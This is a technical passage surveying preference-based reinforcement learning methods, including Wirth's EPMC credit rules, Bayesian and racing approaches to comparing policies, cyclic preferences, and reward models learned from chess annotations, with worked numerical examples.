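With γ = 0.98, the discounted length is 9.96 for route A and 13.07 for route B. At J2 the remaining discounted lengths are 6.59 and 9.96, and at J3 they are 3.88 and 4.80. This gives:

| Junction | A's share to come | B's share to come | Factor y | Evidence stored |
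|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| J2 | 66% | 76% | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| J3 | 39% | 37% | 1.06 | none |

Since fewer steps are better, a factor below 1 favours route A. At J2 the rule therefore records A's corridor as 13 per cent shorter than B's. At J3 the factor favours B, which contradicts the judge, so the rule discards the factor as a probable estimation error.

J2 gets all the credit. This is better than the probabilistic rule's 2/3 for every junction, because A gained three steps of its four-step lead after J2. The true ratio of costs from J2 onwards is 0.66, so the rule's direction is correct, but it understates the difference.

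The result at J3 is wrong, since route A needed 3 steps from there and route B needed 4. The error comes from setting x to 1. If the two routes have equal totals although A is shorter, each of A's steps must add about 31 per cent more to the total than each of B's, which makes the total for A's last stretch appear higher than B's. If the judge could report the actual ratio of 0.76, the factors would be 0.76, 0.66 and 0.81, which are the correct ratios at the three junctions.

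J1 gets no update, and the same would be true of the starting state in any example. Both routes are still entirely ahead at the start, so the factor there is always 1. The numerical rule therefore learns nothing about the opening action from a plain preference. It can learn about J1 only from runs that reach it later.

The lengths alone determine the sizes of the factors, and the verdict only determines which factors to keep. Suppose the judge had preferred B because A passes through a room where people are trying to work. Each factor would become its reciprocal. The factor at J2 would become 1.15 and the rule would discard it, while the factor at J3 would become 0.94 and count in favour of B's corridor. This would happen even if the room lay between J1 and J2 and had nothing to do with the choice at J3.

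### Adding new evidence to old

Unlike the 2012 algorithm, EPMC keeps its evidence from one round to the next. It has a table with an entry for each state and pair of actions, and updates each entry gradually:

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · new evidence

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the verdict on the two routes moves the entry for J2 from 0 to −0.013, and ten such verdicts move it to about −0.086. Old evidence still counts, but with less weight over time, so the learner can change a policy before judging it thoroughly. A drawback of the equations as they stand is that the evidence about the opening action is always 0, so each new verdict pulls that action's stored value back towards 0 and gradually erases what the learner had found out about it from other runs.

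The table has separate entries for the two orders of a pair. If A's corridor costs 13 per cent less than B's, then B's costs 15 per cent more than A's, because 1/0.87 is about 1.15. Keeping both entries allows some errors to offset each other. The rule understates the lead of whichever action wins a comparison, and Wirth averages the estimates from comparisons that a wins with those from comparisons that a′ wins. This helps when each action wins some of the time. If one action always wins, every error goes in the same direction and the estimated lead stays too small, though the order of the two actions is still right.

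To choose between several corridors, the learner needs one score for each. The entries are no longer probabilities, so pairwise coupling does not apply. The numerical rule averages an action's relative values against all the other actions. Suppose J2 has a third, untried corridor with entries of 0. A's corridor scores about −0.07, the untried one 0, and B's 0.08. Lower scores are better, so the robot prefers A's corridor and ranks the untried one ahead of B's.

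### How many comparisons each rule needs

Wirth compared the two rules on three simulated tasks. Two of them, cart pole and mountain car, were versions of the pole-balancing and valley tasks from the earlier work. In the third, acrobot, a hanging chain of two links has to swing its tip above a line, with a motor only at the joint between the links. Each task had three actions. Wirth divided every dimension of the state into ten intervals, which produced 100 cells for cart pole and mountain car and 10,000 for acrobot.

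A program generated the preferences by choosing whichever run had the higher discounted return, with γ = 0.98. Cart pole gave a reward for every step the pole stayed up, and the other two tasks gave a penalty for every step before the goal. Wirth tried 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 runs per round, kept the total number of preferences the same, and reported the median and quartiles of 100 trials.

| Task | Preferences per round, numerical rule | Preferences per round, probabilistic rule | Better rule |
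|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 1 | 15 | Numerical, by a wide margin |
| Mountain car | 1 | 1 | About equal |
| Acrobot | 1 | 45 | Numerical, by a wide margin |

Each number is the fewest preferences per round with which a rule converged reliably. With one preference per round on cart pole, the probabilistic rule's median result had not converged after 600 preferences. On mountain car, the probabilistic rule learned slightly faster, but the numerical rule ended with a slightly better policy.

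Once a rule had enough preferences per round to converge, adding more did not help. Wirth concluded that it is better to change the policy early and ask about the new one than to evaluate the old one more precisely. This makes sense for a learner that keeps its evidence, since the next round can correct errors from the current one.

The probabilistic rule probably needed larger rounds for two reasons. Its evidence about each state is weak when many states overlap, so it benefits from averaging several verdicts before the policy changes. It also relies on good behaviour outside the overlap, which the exploratory first run doesn't provide, and a larger round reduces that run's influence. Neither reason explains why mountain car was easier. It was the only task in which runs started from random points across the state space, which may have given the learner useful comparisons that it would otherwise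 have had to reach by exploring.

A consistent judge does not have to make all 45 comparisons. A good sorting procedure can put the ten runs in order with 22 comparisons and infer the remaining verdicts. This does not work if the judge sometimes contradicts earlier answers.

EPMC seems to need far fewer preferences than the 2012 algorithm. The 2012 algorithm uses 300 preferences per round, so on cart pole and mountain car it would finish only one round with the number that EPMC needs to converge. Wirth therefore did not plot the two against each other. But this compares only how many preferences they use, and nobody tested the 2012 algorithm with smaller rounds and a gradual update. Those changes might improve it too, as suggested by the finding that early policy changes help more than precise evaluations.

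The numerical rule also had an advantage. It assumes that the return depends only on the number of steps, which was true in all three tasks, and the designer had specified whether steps were good or bad. An agent with that information could have ranked most of the runs by counting steps, without a judge. Wirth rightly takes the results as evidence that prior knowledge helps, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which the judge knows something that the length of a run doesn't reveal.

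The numerical rule did best with η at about 0.35 on cart pole and mountain car and about 0.6 on acrobot, and extreme values slowed it down. On mountain car, η made little difference to the probabilistic rule. Wirth found good settings by trying 1,000 combinations, which was easy because a program judged the comparisons. A person would have to give 600,000 answers to test each combination once with 600 comparisons.

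### Preferences against rewards

Wirth ran SARSA on the same tasks to measure how much information the preferences lose. SARSA is a standard method that updates its action values after every step, using that step's reward. The comparison counted runs instead of preferences, and EPMC used ten runs per round.

SARSA was clearly better on cart pole and better by a smaller margin on acrobot. On mountain car it was only slightly ahead, and only after Wirth had doubled the search for good settings from 625 combinations to 1,250. The abstract of *EPMC* had been more favorable to the preference method. It reported somewhat slower convergence than SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that also passes each reward back to earlier steps, but final policies that were "almost as good or better". In both accounts, learning from rewards was faster. The mountain car result shows that the ranking of the final policies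 can depend on the amount of tuning.

Wirth then tested which part of the lost information mattered. In a version with *graded preferences*, the judge reported the exact ratio x instead of just naming the better run. This removed the loss from binarization but still gave the learner no separate information about individual steps. Graded preferences improved results only slightly on all three tasks.

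That is surprising at first, because in the two-route example the exact ratio corrects J3 and adds evidence about J1. But a greedy policy needs only the order of the actions, and later comparisons can supply what one comparison missed. Wirth argues that SARSA leads because rewards provide evidence about every action in a run, while preferences provide evidence only about the states the two runs share. A run of 500 steps gives SARSA 500 rewards. If two such runs share 20 states, the preference learner can use one verdict for those 20 states and learns nothing about the other 480 steps of either run.

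### When steps differ in cost

The numerical rule assumes that rewards are nearly equal throughout a run. Wirth argues that many real tasks come close enough, including navigation with a fixed penalty per step, finding the shortest successful plan, and games in which only the final result counts. In their survey, however, Wirth and colleagues note that many domains do not satisfy the assumption.

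Games are the weakest of these examples. If the only reward comes at the end, all of it is still to come at every position, but the rule would treat part of it as already collected. If two games shared a position that came late in one and early in the other, the rule would rate the moves played there differently even if both had led to the same result.

To test the assumption directly, Wirth used a grid of 5 × 5 squares in which the agent had to travel from the upper left corner to the lower right. The penalties for steps came from a normal distribution, and a larger standard deviation meant a larger violation of the assumption. The losses below are relative to the best policy that SARSA found:

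| Average penalty | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of average | Loss, plain preferences | Loss, graded preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 2 | 4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 10.2% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 16.66 | 33% | 17.1% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 33% | 16.4% | 11.7% |

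The loss depends on the size of the deviation relative to the average penalty. The loss is 4.3 per cent in each of two tasks with a relative deviation of 10 per cent, although the penalties in one are five times as large as in the other. For larger relative deviations, the loss with plain preferences is roughly half the relative deviation.

Wirth describes this as a graceful decline, with substantial losses only for extreme violations. But a deviation of one third of the average is not extreme for practical tasks. If a delivery robot bumps into somebody on one step out of a hundred, that step might deserve a penalty a hundred times larger than any other. The grid experiment could not have used much larger deviations without breaking another assumption, because a noticeable number of penalties would have turned into rewards.

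The table also shows an exception to the finding that graded preferences add little, since they reduce the loss by about a third when the deviations are largest. This is expected, because the exact ratio contains information about unequal step costs that the lengths of the runs do not. The gains were small on cart pole, mountain car and acrobot, where all steps were alike.

### Human judges and larger tasks

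In these experiments, a program compared the runs in place of a human judge. It made no mistakes, however many pairs it compared, and used the same discount factor as the learner. People are less reliable, especially when two runs are nearly equally good, and such pairs become common as the policy improves. EPMC requires a comparison of every pair in a round, even when the answer is unlikely to be informative. Neither credit rule allows for errors, so a mistaken preference for route B would count as evidence for B's corridor at J3. In later work on chess games annotated by human experts, Wirth found that noise was the most serious problem with human preferences.

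A judge may also see things that are missing from the learner's description of the state. Suppose the robot's state is just its location, but the judge can see whether it is carrying a full cup of coffee. The judge can then distinguish J2 with the coffee from J2 without it, while the robot treats both as the same state. Wirth and colleagues point out that explicitly dividing credit requires the judge's criterion to depend only on the states and actions that the learner can observe.

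The size of the task sets a stricter limit. With three actions there are six ordered pairs per state, so the table has 600 entries for mountain car and 60,000 for acrobot. A robot arm with seven joints has at least 14 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint, and ten intervals per dimension would produce 10¹⁴ cells. A table that large is hard to store, and two runs through so many cells will rarely visit the same one. As a rough illustration, if two runs of 500 steps visited cells at random, they would coincide about 25 times on average among 10,000 cells, but only about once in every four pairs of runs among a million. Real runs follow similar paths and would coincide more often, especially near the start, but their overlap would also shrink as the number of cells grew.

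If two runs share only the start state, the numerical rule learns nothing from the preference between them, because its factor there is always 1. In that case the probabilistic rule assigns all the credit to the first action, as the 2012 algorithm does, and so loses the advantage of learning from every visit. With larger cells, runs would share more states, but each cell would also group situations that call for different actions. In mountain car, each cell already covers a tenth of the track and a tenth of the range of speeds. Comparing similar states instead of identical ones would require a similarity measure designed for each task.

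Wirth identified the lack of evidence outside the shared states as the approach's main limitation and turned to learning a numerical function that can also score runs nobody has judged. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann estimated such a reward function for tasks with continuous states and actions. According to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most methods that learn a reward from pairs of segments now use the Bradley–Terry model, which does not require the segments to share any states.

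## Judging whole policies without dividing credit

The probabilistic rule and EPMC both divide credit for a preference among the states that two trajectories share, and both assign some of that credit incorrectly. Other researchers of the same period instead treated a preference between two trajectories as evidence about the policies that produced them, without trying to determine which step led to the preference.

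The argument for judging whole policies is that the designer wants a better policy. A judge's preference for route A over route B is weak evidence that the policy behind A is better, since luck may have helped, but luck averages out over many runs. Any conclusion about the corridor at J2 needs a further assumption, such as equal credit or equal step costs. If that assumption is false, more comparisons only increase the learner's confidence in a wrong answer.

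Some preferences cannot be divided into rewards for individual steps. Suppose a security robot has time for two visits in a building with an east wing and a west wing. The judge wants both wings checked, and so prefers east–west to east–east and to west–west. If each visit earned a reward of e in the east wing and w in the west wing, these preferences would require e + w > 2e and e + w > 2w. These inequalities imply both w > e and e > w, which is impossible. A designer could fix this by adding past visits to the state, but would first have to discover that the judge cares about them.

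The main objection to judging whole policies is that there are too many of them. A robot with two choices at each of ten junctions has 1,024 possible policies, and comparing two of them gives no information about the other 1,022 unless something connects them. Dividing credit connects policies because they share choices at the junctions. Without it, a method needs another way to connect policies or a very large number of comparisons.

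### A probability for every policy

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever run looks more like it. The learner starts with a probability distribution over all the policies it could follow and revises the distribution after each answer.

Wilson and colleagues describe every policy in the same form, as a list of numbers θ. These numbers weight features of the state, such as the angle of a pole, and so determine the probability of each action. Their lists have between 12 and 100 numbers. Before the first answer, each number has a normal distribution centered on 0, which makes extreme policies unlikely.

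A question shows the judge two segments that start in the same state. The difference between two segments adds up, step by step, how far apart their states and actions are:

f(ξ, ξ′) = Σ ( ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖ )

Let d(ξ, θ) be the average difference between segment ξ and the segments that policy θ would produce from the same start. If θ is the target, the judge prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

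P(1 preferred | θ) = Φ( (d(ξ₂, θ) − d(ξ₁, θ)) / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, and a larger σ means a less reliable judge. The method then applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying each policy's old probability by the probability of the judge's answer under that policy.

Suppose two candidate policies start out equally likely, and σ is 1. The preferred segment differs by 1 from what policy 1 would do, and the rejected segment differs by 3. Under policy 1, the answer therefore had a probability of Φ(2), or 0.98. For policy 2, the differences are 2.5 and 1.5, which gives Φ(−1), or 0.16. After the answer, policy 1 has a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.16), or 86 per cent, calculated without assigning credit to any individual action.

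With real-valued θ there are infinitely many policies, so the learner cannot list them. It samples them using *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk through the space of policies that spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability. Wilson and colleagues chose hybrid Monte Carlo, a version that uses the slope of the probability to steer the walk towards likely policies. The learner estimates that slope by simulating segments, so it needs a simulator. It then adopts the most probable policy in the sample.

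The learner also uses the sample to choose questions. In *query by disagreement*, it picks a start state, draws two policies from the sample, and asks the judge to compare the resulting segments only if they differ enough, so the judge doesn't have to compare near-identical behaviour. In *expected belief change*, the learner generates many candidate questions, estimates how far each possible answer would shift the distribution, and asks the question with the largest expected shift. This takes about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

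Wilson and colleagues tested both criteria on four simulated tasks. On mountain car, the learner needed more than 500 answers to random questions to do as well as it did with 50 answers to questions chosen by expected belief change. Many of the random questions compared policies that behaved almost identically. On acrobot, where the target was a balanced handstand, 25 random questions were enough, so careful selection helped little. It also helped little on a bicycle-balancing task, where the learner started every segment close to balance because no policy can save the bicycle from most other positions. Poor policies were easy to recognise from these starting points.

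These counts are low, but the conditions were favourable. The judge was a program with a hand-designed target policy, and it answered using the same distance formula that the learner assumed. The experiments show that the learner can recover a target from such answers, but they don't test whether people judge by distance.

In the security robot example, the distance can give wrong predictions. Suppose both orders of visiting the wings are equally good, the target policy picks each half the time, and the difference between two routes is the number of steps at which they visit different wings. East–west differs by 0 from itself and by 2 from west–east, while east–east differs by 1 from each, so both have an average difference of 1 from the target. The model therefore predicts that the judge won't care whether the robot checks one wing or both. If the target always goes east first, the model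 correctly predicts that the judge prefers east–west to east–east, but it ranks west–east last, below staying in the west wing throughout.

Wirth and colleagues add that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks, especially those with high-dimensional states, and that choosing a form for the policy requires knowledge of the task. But these assumptions let the learner get information about every policy from each answer and keep using old answers as its policy changes.

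### Scoring a run by how it spends its time

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had no target policy and scored each run instead. They were interested in swarms of small robots, where a designer can see whether the swarm has done well but may not know what each robot should do to achieve that.

They could not attach the score to the numbers that define a policy, because a small change in a neural network's weights can turn a robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything that follows. They scored the behaviour instead. The robot groups its sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a run by the share of time it spent in each. The score is a weighted sum of these shares:

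U(τ) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Suppose there are three clusters: open floor, near a wall, and pushing against a wall. The preferred run has shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, and the other run has 50, 20 and 30 per cent. The learner chooses the smallest weights that put the preferred run ahead by 1, in this case 2.5, 0 and −2.5. With many verdicts, it may have to violate some, at a penalty. The robot then tries new policies on its own, scores them with U plus a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour, and shows the judge the most promising one.

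Wirth and colleagues class this among the methods that avoid the credit problem by scoring whole runs. But the score assigns a value to every step. If all runs have the same length, U is the average weight of the clusters the robot passed through, so it ranks runs exactly as a sum of per-step rewards would. It fails on the security robot example for the same reason: a half-and-half patrol always scores halfway between the two one-sided patrols and can never beat both. The method doesn't decide which step led to a particular verdict, but in effect it still divides credit among steps according to time spent.

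In a simulated maze, a robot with eight infrared sensors used a score learned from a judge's preferences and reached the goal after the judge had watched 39 runs on average. An evolutionary search that used the preferences directly, without a learned score, needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score was about ten times as efficient. Learning the score from the network's weights instead of from behaviour did not reduce the number of runs needed. The figure of 39 understates the judge's work because the judge had to place each new run in a ranking of all the earlier ones, and sorting 39 runs takes roughly 150 pairwise comparisons.

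Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced this to one comparison per run, always against the best run so far, and chose the new runs more carefully. Many different sets of weights fit the judge's past answers. For a candidate run x, the learner averages over all of them:

EUS(x) = average of max( U(x), U(best so far) )

EUS stands for expected utility of selection. It uses a maximum because the judge will keep whichever run is better. Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and both give the current best run a score of 5. A safe candidate scores 6 under both sets, so its EUS is 6. A risky candidate scores 9 under one set and 1 under the other. Its average score is only 5, but if it scores 1, the judge keeps the old run, so its EUS is (9 + 5)/2 = 7 and the learner shows it instead of the safe one. In practice, the exact average takes too much computation, so the learner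 approximates it with one representative set of weights for each possible answer.

On mountain car and a 12-month version of the cancer-treatment task, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration, after 15 comparisons. The policies were neural networks with 37 and 397 weights, far more than 15 yes-or-no answers could determine. But the answers only have to determine a rough score, and the learner works out the rest in practice runs without a judge. In both tasks, a program supplied the answers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag later tried a related method on a real robot, the e-puck, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

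Both the 2011 and 2012 papers acknowledge that a judge may like or dislike a run because of one fragment. Time shares are badly suited to capturing this, because a single collision in 1,000 steps changes a share by only 0.001. The learner would need a very large weight for the collision to matter, but it favors small weights.

### Comparing policies by win rate

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning: evolutionary direct policy search using a preference-based racing algorithm*, compared policies without using a distance or a score. One policy beats another if its runs win more than half of the comparisons, with incomparable runs counting as half a win each. The method works with any rule for comparing two runs, including the one for the security robot.

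The learner searches with an evolution strategy. In the experiments, it draws seven policies at random around a current centre, keeps the best three, and shifts the next draw towards them. Selecting the best three doesn't require a numerical score for each policy, so preferences can replace rewards without any change to the search.

A *racing algorithm* finds the best three. It produces a few runs of each policy, compares every run of one policy with every run of another, and puts a margin of error around the win rate. A pair is settled once the margin no longer includes one half, and the algorithm stops producing runs for a policy when they can no longer affect the selection. With n runs of each policy, the margin is

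± √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance of an error. To tell a win rate of 60 per cent from 50 per cent with δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs about 185 runs of each policy, which makes more than 34,000 comparisons. A human judge could compare each run with just one run of the other policy, since the guaranteed margin would be the same, but that would still take 185 answers. There are 21 pairs among seven policies, and the algorithm has to use a smaller δ for each pair to keep the total risk of error down. Busa-Fekete and colleagues limited the cost by allowing at most 100 runs per policy and a total error rate of 20 per cent.

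The next draw consists of new policies, so the comparisons begin again. Wirth and colleagues point out that this method cannot reuse its preferences. It assumes neither a distance between policies nor a score for each one, so a win of policy 1 over policy 2 implies nothing about policy 3.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the method on the cancer-treatment task, using Fürnkranz and colleagues' rule for comparing patients. They allowed each learning method 10,000 simulated treatment runs. No competing method beat the new one on tumour size, toxicity or deaths without doing worse on another of the three. In a second version of the task with a lower risk of death, the new method and the 2012 algorithm had the best survival rates but earned no more of Zhao and colleagues' numerical reward than constant or random doses did. Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward fails to express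 the real objective.

### When preferences form a cycle

The earlier example of three corridors showed that win rates can go round in a circle. A search that keeps the "best" policies then needs a definition of best. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, use three loaded dice to show what such a definition might be. Each die stands for a policy, and a higher number is a better outcome:

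| Policy | Outcomes | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (five times in six) or 1 | – | 69% | 42% |
| B | 3 (five times in six) or 6 | 31% | – | 58% |
| C | 2 or 5, equally often | 58% | 42% | – |

Policy A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, even though all three average 3.5. This cycle arises only because the comparisons count wins and ignore their size. A learner given the numbers would rate the policies as equal.

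A policy that no other policy beats is a *Condorcet winner*, a term from the theory of elections. A, B and C have no Condorcet winner among them. The usual substitute is the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. If a fourth policy D always produces a 1, then A, B and C each beat D, and the Smith set is {A, B, C}. The racing algorithm ranks policies by how many others they beat, which gives A, B and C two wins each and D none. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that, with high probability and enough runs, the selection includes the whole Smith set if there is room for it, and otherwise consists only of its members. In this example, a selection of three would be A, B and C, and a selection of two would be any two of them. The guarantee covers a single race and does not show that the search as a whole finds a good policy.

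A learner that must settle on one policy can randomise. In this example, it should pick A, B or C before each run, with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. Each of the three policies then wins half the time against the mixture. In a game where two players each choose a policy and the better outcome wins, both players using this mixture is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither can gain by switching.

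Gilbert and colleagues find the equilibrium by *fictitious play*, in which the learner repeatedly looks for the best reply to everything it has done so far. Finding each reply is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the learner has so far chosen A two thirds of the time and B one third. An outcome of 5 would beat 17 in 18 of the learner's past results and lose to 1 in 18, so a run that ends in 5 earns a reward of 16/18, while a run that ends in 2 earns −14/18. Q-learning can then learn which actions lead to the rewarding outcomes. The rewards change as the learner's past results accumulate, and Gilbert and colleagues proved that the process converges to a nearly optimal mixture.

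Whether this is the right goal depends on the task. Their example is a racing driver, who wants to finish ahead of the others and has no natural number for how bad it is to crash out. The average matters more for the delivery robot that sometimes finds the door shut.

### Self-play, dialogue and gradients

Later work turned the same game into practical training methods. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) has the current policy compete with itself. The learner draws several runs from the policy, compares each run with the others, and rewards each run with the share of comparisons it wins. If a judge ranks four runs from best to worst, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A standard algorithm then makes the winning runs more likely.

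This approach allows for cyclic preferences and for judgements that do not add up over steps, but a standard reinforcement learning algorithm still has to divide credit among the actions. The simplest one makes every action in a winning run more likely, including the bad ones, and relies on a large number of runs to cancel out the mistakes.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) estimate a value for each reply, even though the judge compares whole conversations. This preference-based Q-value is the probability that the judge will prefer the conversation if the system gives that reply now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose a tutoring program can either ask the student a question or give the answer. If the judge prefers conversations that continue with the question 60 per cent of the time, and those that continue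 with the answer 45 per cent of the time, the question is the better reply.

Individual replies therefore get credit here only as an average of verdicts on complete conversations. Monte Carlo estimation values an action in the same way, but it averages returns instead of wins. This method does not require the quality of a conversation to be the sum of the quality of its turns. The security robot could likewise learn that going west is good after visiting the east wing, provided its state records that visit.

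Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, returned to comparing policies directly. "Zeroth-order" means that the method estimates a slope from differences in value, without calculating a derivative. The learner nudges the numbers θ by a small amount μ in a random direction v, produces a run with the old policy and a run with the new one, and asks several judges to compare them. If a share p of the judges prefers the new run, the Bradley–Terry model implies that its score is higher by

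ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is 0.41 if six judges out of ten prefer it. The learner averages this difference over many pairs of runs, divides by μ to get the slope in direction v, and moves θ along v in proportion. If the difference is negative, it moves the other way.

Unlike the racing algorithm, this method uses the size of a win as well as its direction, but it assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the judges. A small nudge gives a more accurate slope but produces two policies that win almost equally often. By the margin formula above, distinguishing a win rate of 51 per cent from 50 per cent takes about 18,000 comparisons. A larger nudge makes the difference easier to detect, but the slope is less accurate. As in the race, each comparison applies only to a small range of similar policies, so the learner needs new comparisons once it has moved on.

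### Choosing the next question now

The idea of choosing questions to suit the learner's uncertainty has lasted better than the models that Wilson and Akrour built around it. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use it for a delivery robot that must learn how its user weighs travel time against different kinds of terrain. They assume a reward that adds up over steps, so they do not share the view that credit should stay undivided, but their method resembles the work of 2012.

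The learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights. It draws varied sets of weights from it, finds the best route for each set, and treats every pair of routes as a possible question. It then asks the question with the highest *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely. The information gain is about half a bit if they predict opposite answers with 90 per cent confidence, and zero if they predict the same answer with the same confidence.

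In a particular building, all the plausible weights may lead to the same route, in which case no question there is useful. CRED therefore also searches over imagined versions of the map, for instance with gravel in place of grass, until it finds one where the candidate routes differ in an informative way. Tung and colleagues report that CRED learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and that participants in a user study found it less mentally demanding.

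Maximising information gain differs from APRIL's goal. A user's preference for grass over gravel may reveal a lot about the weights, but it is irrelevant when the best route avoids both. In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) similarly says that a learner can find the best behaviour without knowing the whole reward function. As an example, Akrour cites Hu and colleagues, who improved results by drawing questions at random from the policy's most recent runs.

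According to the same talk, current methods based on deep neural networks need 500 judgements or more, orders of magnitude more than the older methods that generated their own questions. This is partly because finding the best behaviour for each plausible reward takes a full round of reinforcement learning, which can last hours or days for a large network. That is too long for a judge to wait between questions, so these methods mostly pick their questions from stored runs.

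## Inferring a numerical reward from preferences

Instead of comparing policies directly, most current methods treat each preference as evidence about a hidden reward. They assume that the judge's score for a run is a sum with one number for each step,

R̂(A) = r̂(s₀, a₀) + r̂(s₁, a₁) + …

and that the judge chooses between two runs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these sums as the scores. The learner fits the function r̂, called a *reward model*, to the judge's answers. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy with a high total. Wirth and colleagues call r̂ a utility function, but "reward model" is now the more common name.

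This approach splits the credit assignment problem in two. The reward model has to identify the steps the judge liked, and the reinforcement learning algorithm determines which earlier actions led to them. The drawback is that the approach assumes a trajectory's value is the sum of the rewards for its steps, which rules out some preferences, such as one for a security patrol that visits both wings of a building.

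### Scores from annotated chess games

Chess experts grade individual positions, so their judgements can be used to study how well a score fits human preferences without the credit problem. In a 2015 study that Wirth extended in his dissertation, Wirth and Fürnkranz took preferences from experts' notes on published games. Annotators mark blunders and good moves, and they also grade positions from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. Two positions with different grades give a state preference. Wirth and Fürnkranz compared positions only within a game, because one annotator's "decisive" may be another's "moderate". Their database of 86,767 annotated games provided 5.05 million preferences between positions and 190,000 between moves.

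The score was a weighted sum of 16 features, such as material difference and king safety. Wirth and Fürnkranz learned the weights with a support vector machine, a standard method that fits weights that score each preferred item higher by a clear margin where possible. They put these weights into the chess program Cuckoo and played it against the version with the original, hand-tuned weights. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about five games in eight.

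In the first test, which used only move preferences, the learned weights did clearly better than random ones (2,332 points) but far worse than the original ones (2,966). Position preferences worked much better, but performance soon levelled off as their number grew, and adding move preferences did not help.

The learned weights showed one cause. Relative to the other weights, the weight for material was only 0.13 times the original, while the weight for threatened pieces was 2.84 times the original. Annotators write about interesting positions, so they comment on a brilliant queen sacrifice but rarely point out that a player who has lost a queen for nothing is losing. As a result, the data contain too many positions in which the side with less material is winning. To create clear examples of worse positions, Wirth and Fürnkranz took positions that the annotators had marked as lost and removed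 another piece from the losing side. The weight for material rose to 0.34 times the original and the program played better, though still not as well as the original.

The annotators' preferences were also noisy. Wirth found that they agreed with the ranking from Cuckoo's original weights on 83 per cent of pairs in which one position was decisive for White and the other for Black, but on only 61 per cent of pairs in which each side's advantage was slight.

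The support vector machine's *hinge loss* handles such differences badly, because it favours the same score gap for a narrow majority as for a large one. Let d be the score of the preferred position minus the score of the other. The hinge loss is 1 − d if d is below 1, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is lowest at d = 1 whether experts prefer one kind of position to another 61 per cent of the time or 83 per cent.

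A *sigmoid loss* instead fits the probability 1/(1 + e^−d), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The best d is ln(0.61/0.39) = 0.45 for the narrow majority and ln(0.83/0.17) = 1.59 for the large one, so d is larger when the preference is more reliable. In Wirth's tournament, the sigmoid loss produced a substantially stronger program than the hinge loss, but the program with the original weights still won.

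Finally, Wirth removed every preference that contradicted the original weights. Training with either loss then recovered the original evaluation, even from a random tenth of the data. Wirth concluded that noise, rather than a lack of information, had limited the program's performance. The test shows that the annotated positions are varied enough to determine 16 weights. But it treats every disagreement as the annotator's mistake, when a strong player may have seen something that the 16 features cannot express.

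### A Bayesian reward and a cautious policy

With trajectory preferences, the learner has to find both a reward and a policy. The 2016 algorithm by Wirth and colleagues does this without a model of how the environment responds. One round, as Wirth describes it in the dissertation, goes as follows:

1. Update a probability distribution over the weights of the reward, using a sigmoid probability for each answer. As in the method of Wilson and colleagues, the learner represents this distribution by random samples, but the samples are now rewards instead of policies.
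2. Score every stored step with the new reward, including steps from runs that nobody has judged, and estimate action values from these scores.
3. Improve the policy, but limit how much it changes.
4. Produce ten new runs and ask the judge one question, which compares the best run so far with another run.

Step 3 uses *relative entropy policy search*. Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected action value whose relative entropy from the old policy stays below a limit ε. The solution has the form

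new probability ∝ old probability × e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T)

where V(s) is a baseline for the state, and T grows as the limit gets tighter. Take the junction from the start, where left has an advantage of +2, right has an advantage of −2, and the policy picks each half the time. If this were the only junction, a limit of 0.11 would raise the probability of turning left to 73 per cent, and a limit of 0.33 would raise it to 88 per cent.

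The limit matters because the reward is inferred from very few answers. If the algorithm optimizes fully for that reward immediately, the policy will produce nearly identical runs, and the learner will gain little from comparing them. A new answer can also change the reward so much that an old policy scores higher than the current one. In each round, the algorithm therefore re-evaluates all its earlier policies under the new reward and improves the best of them.

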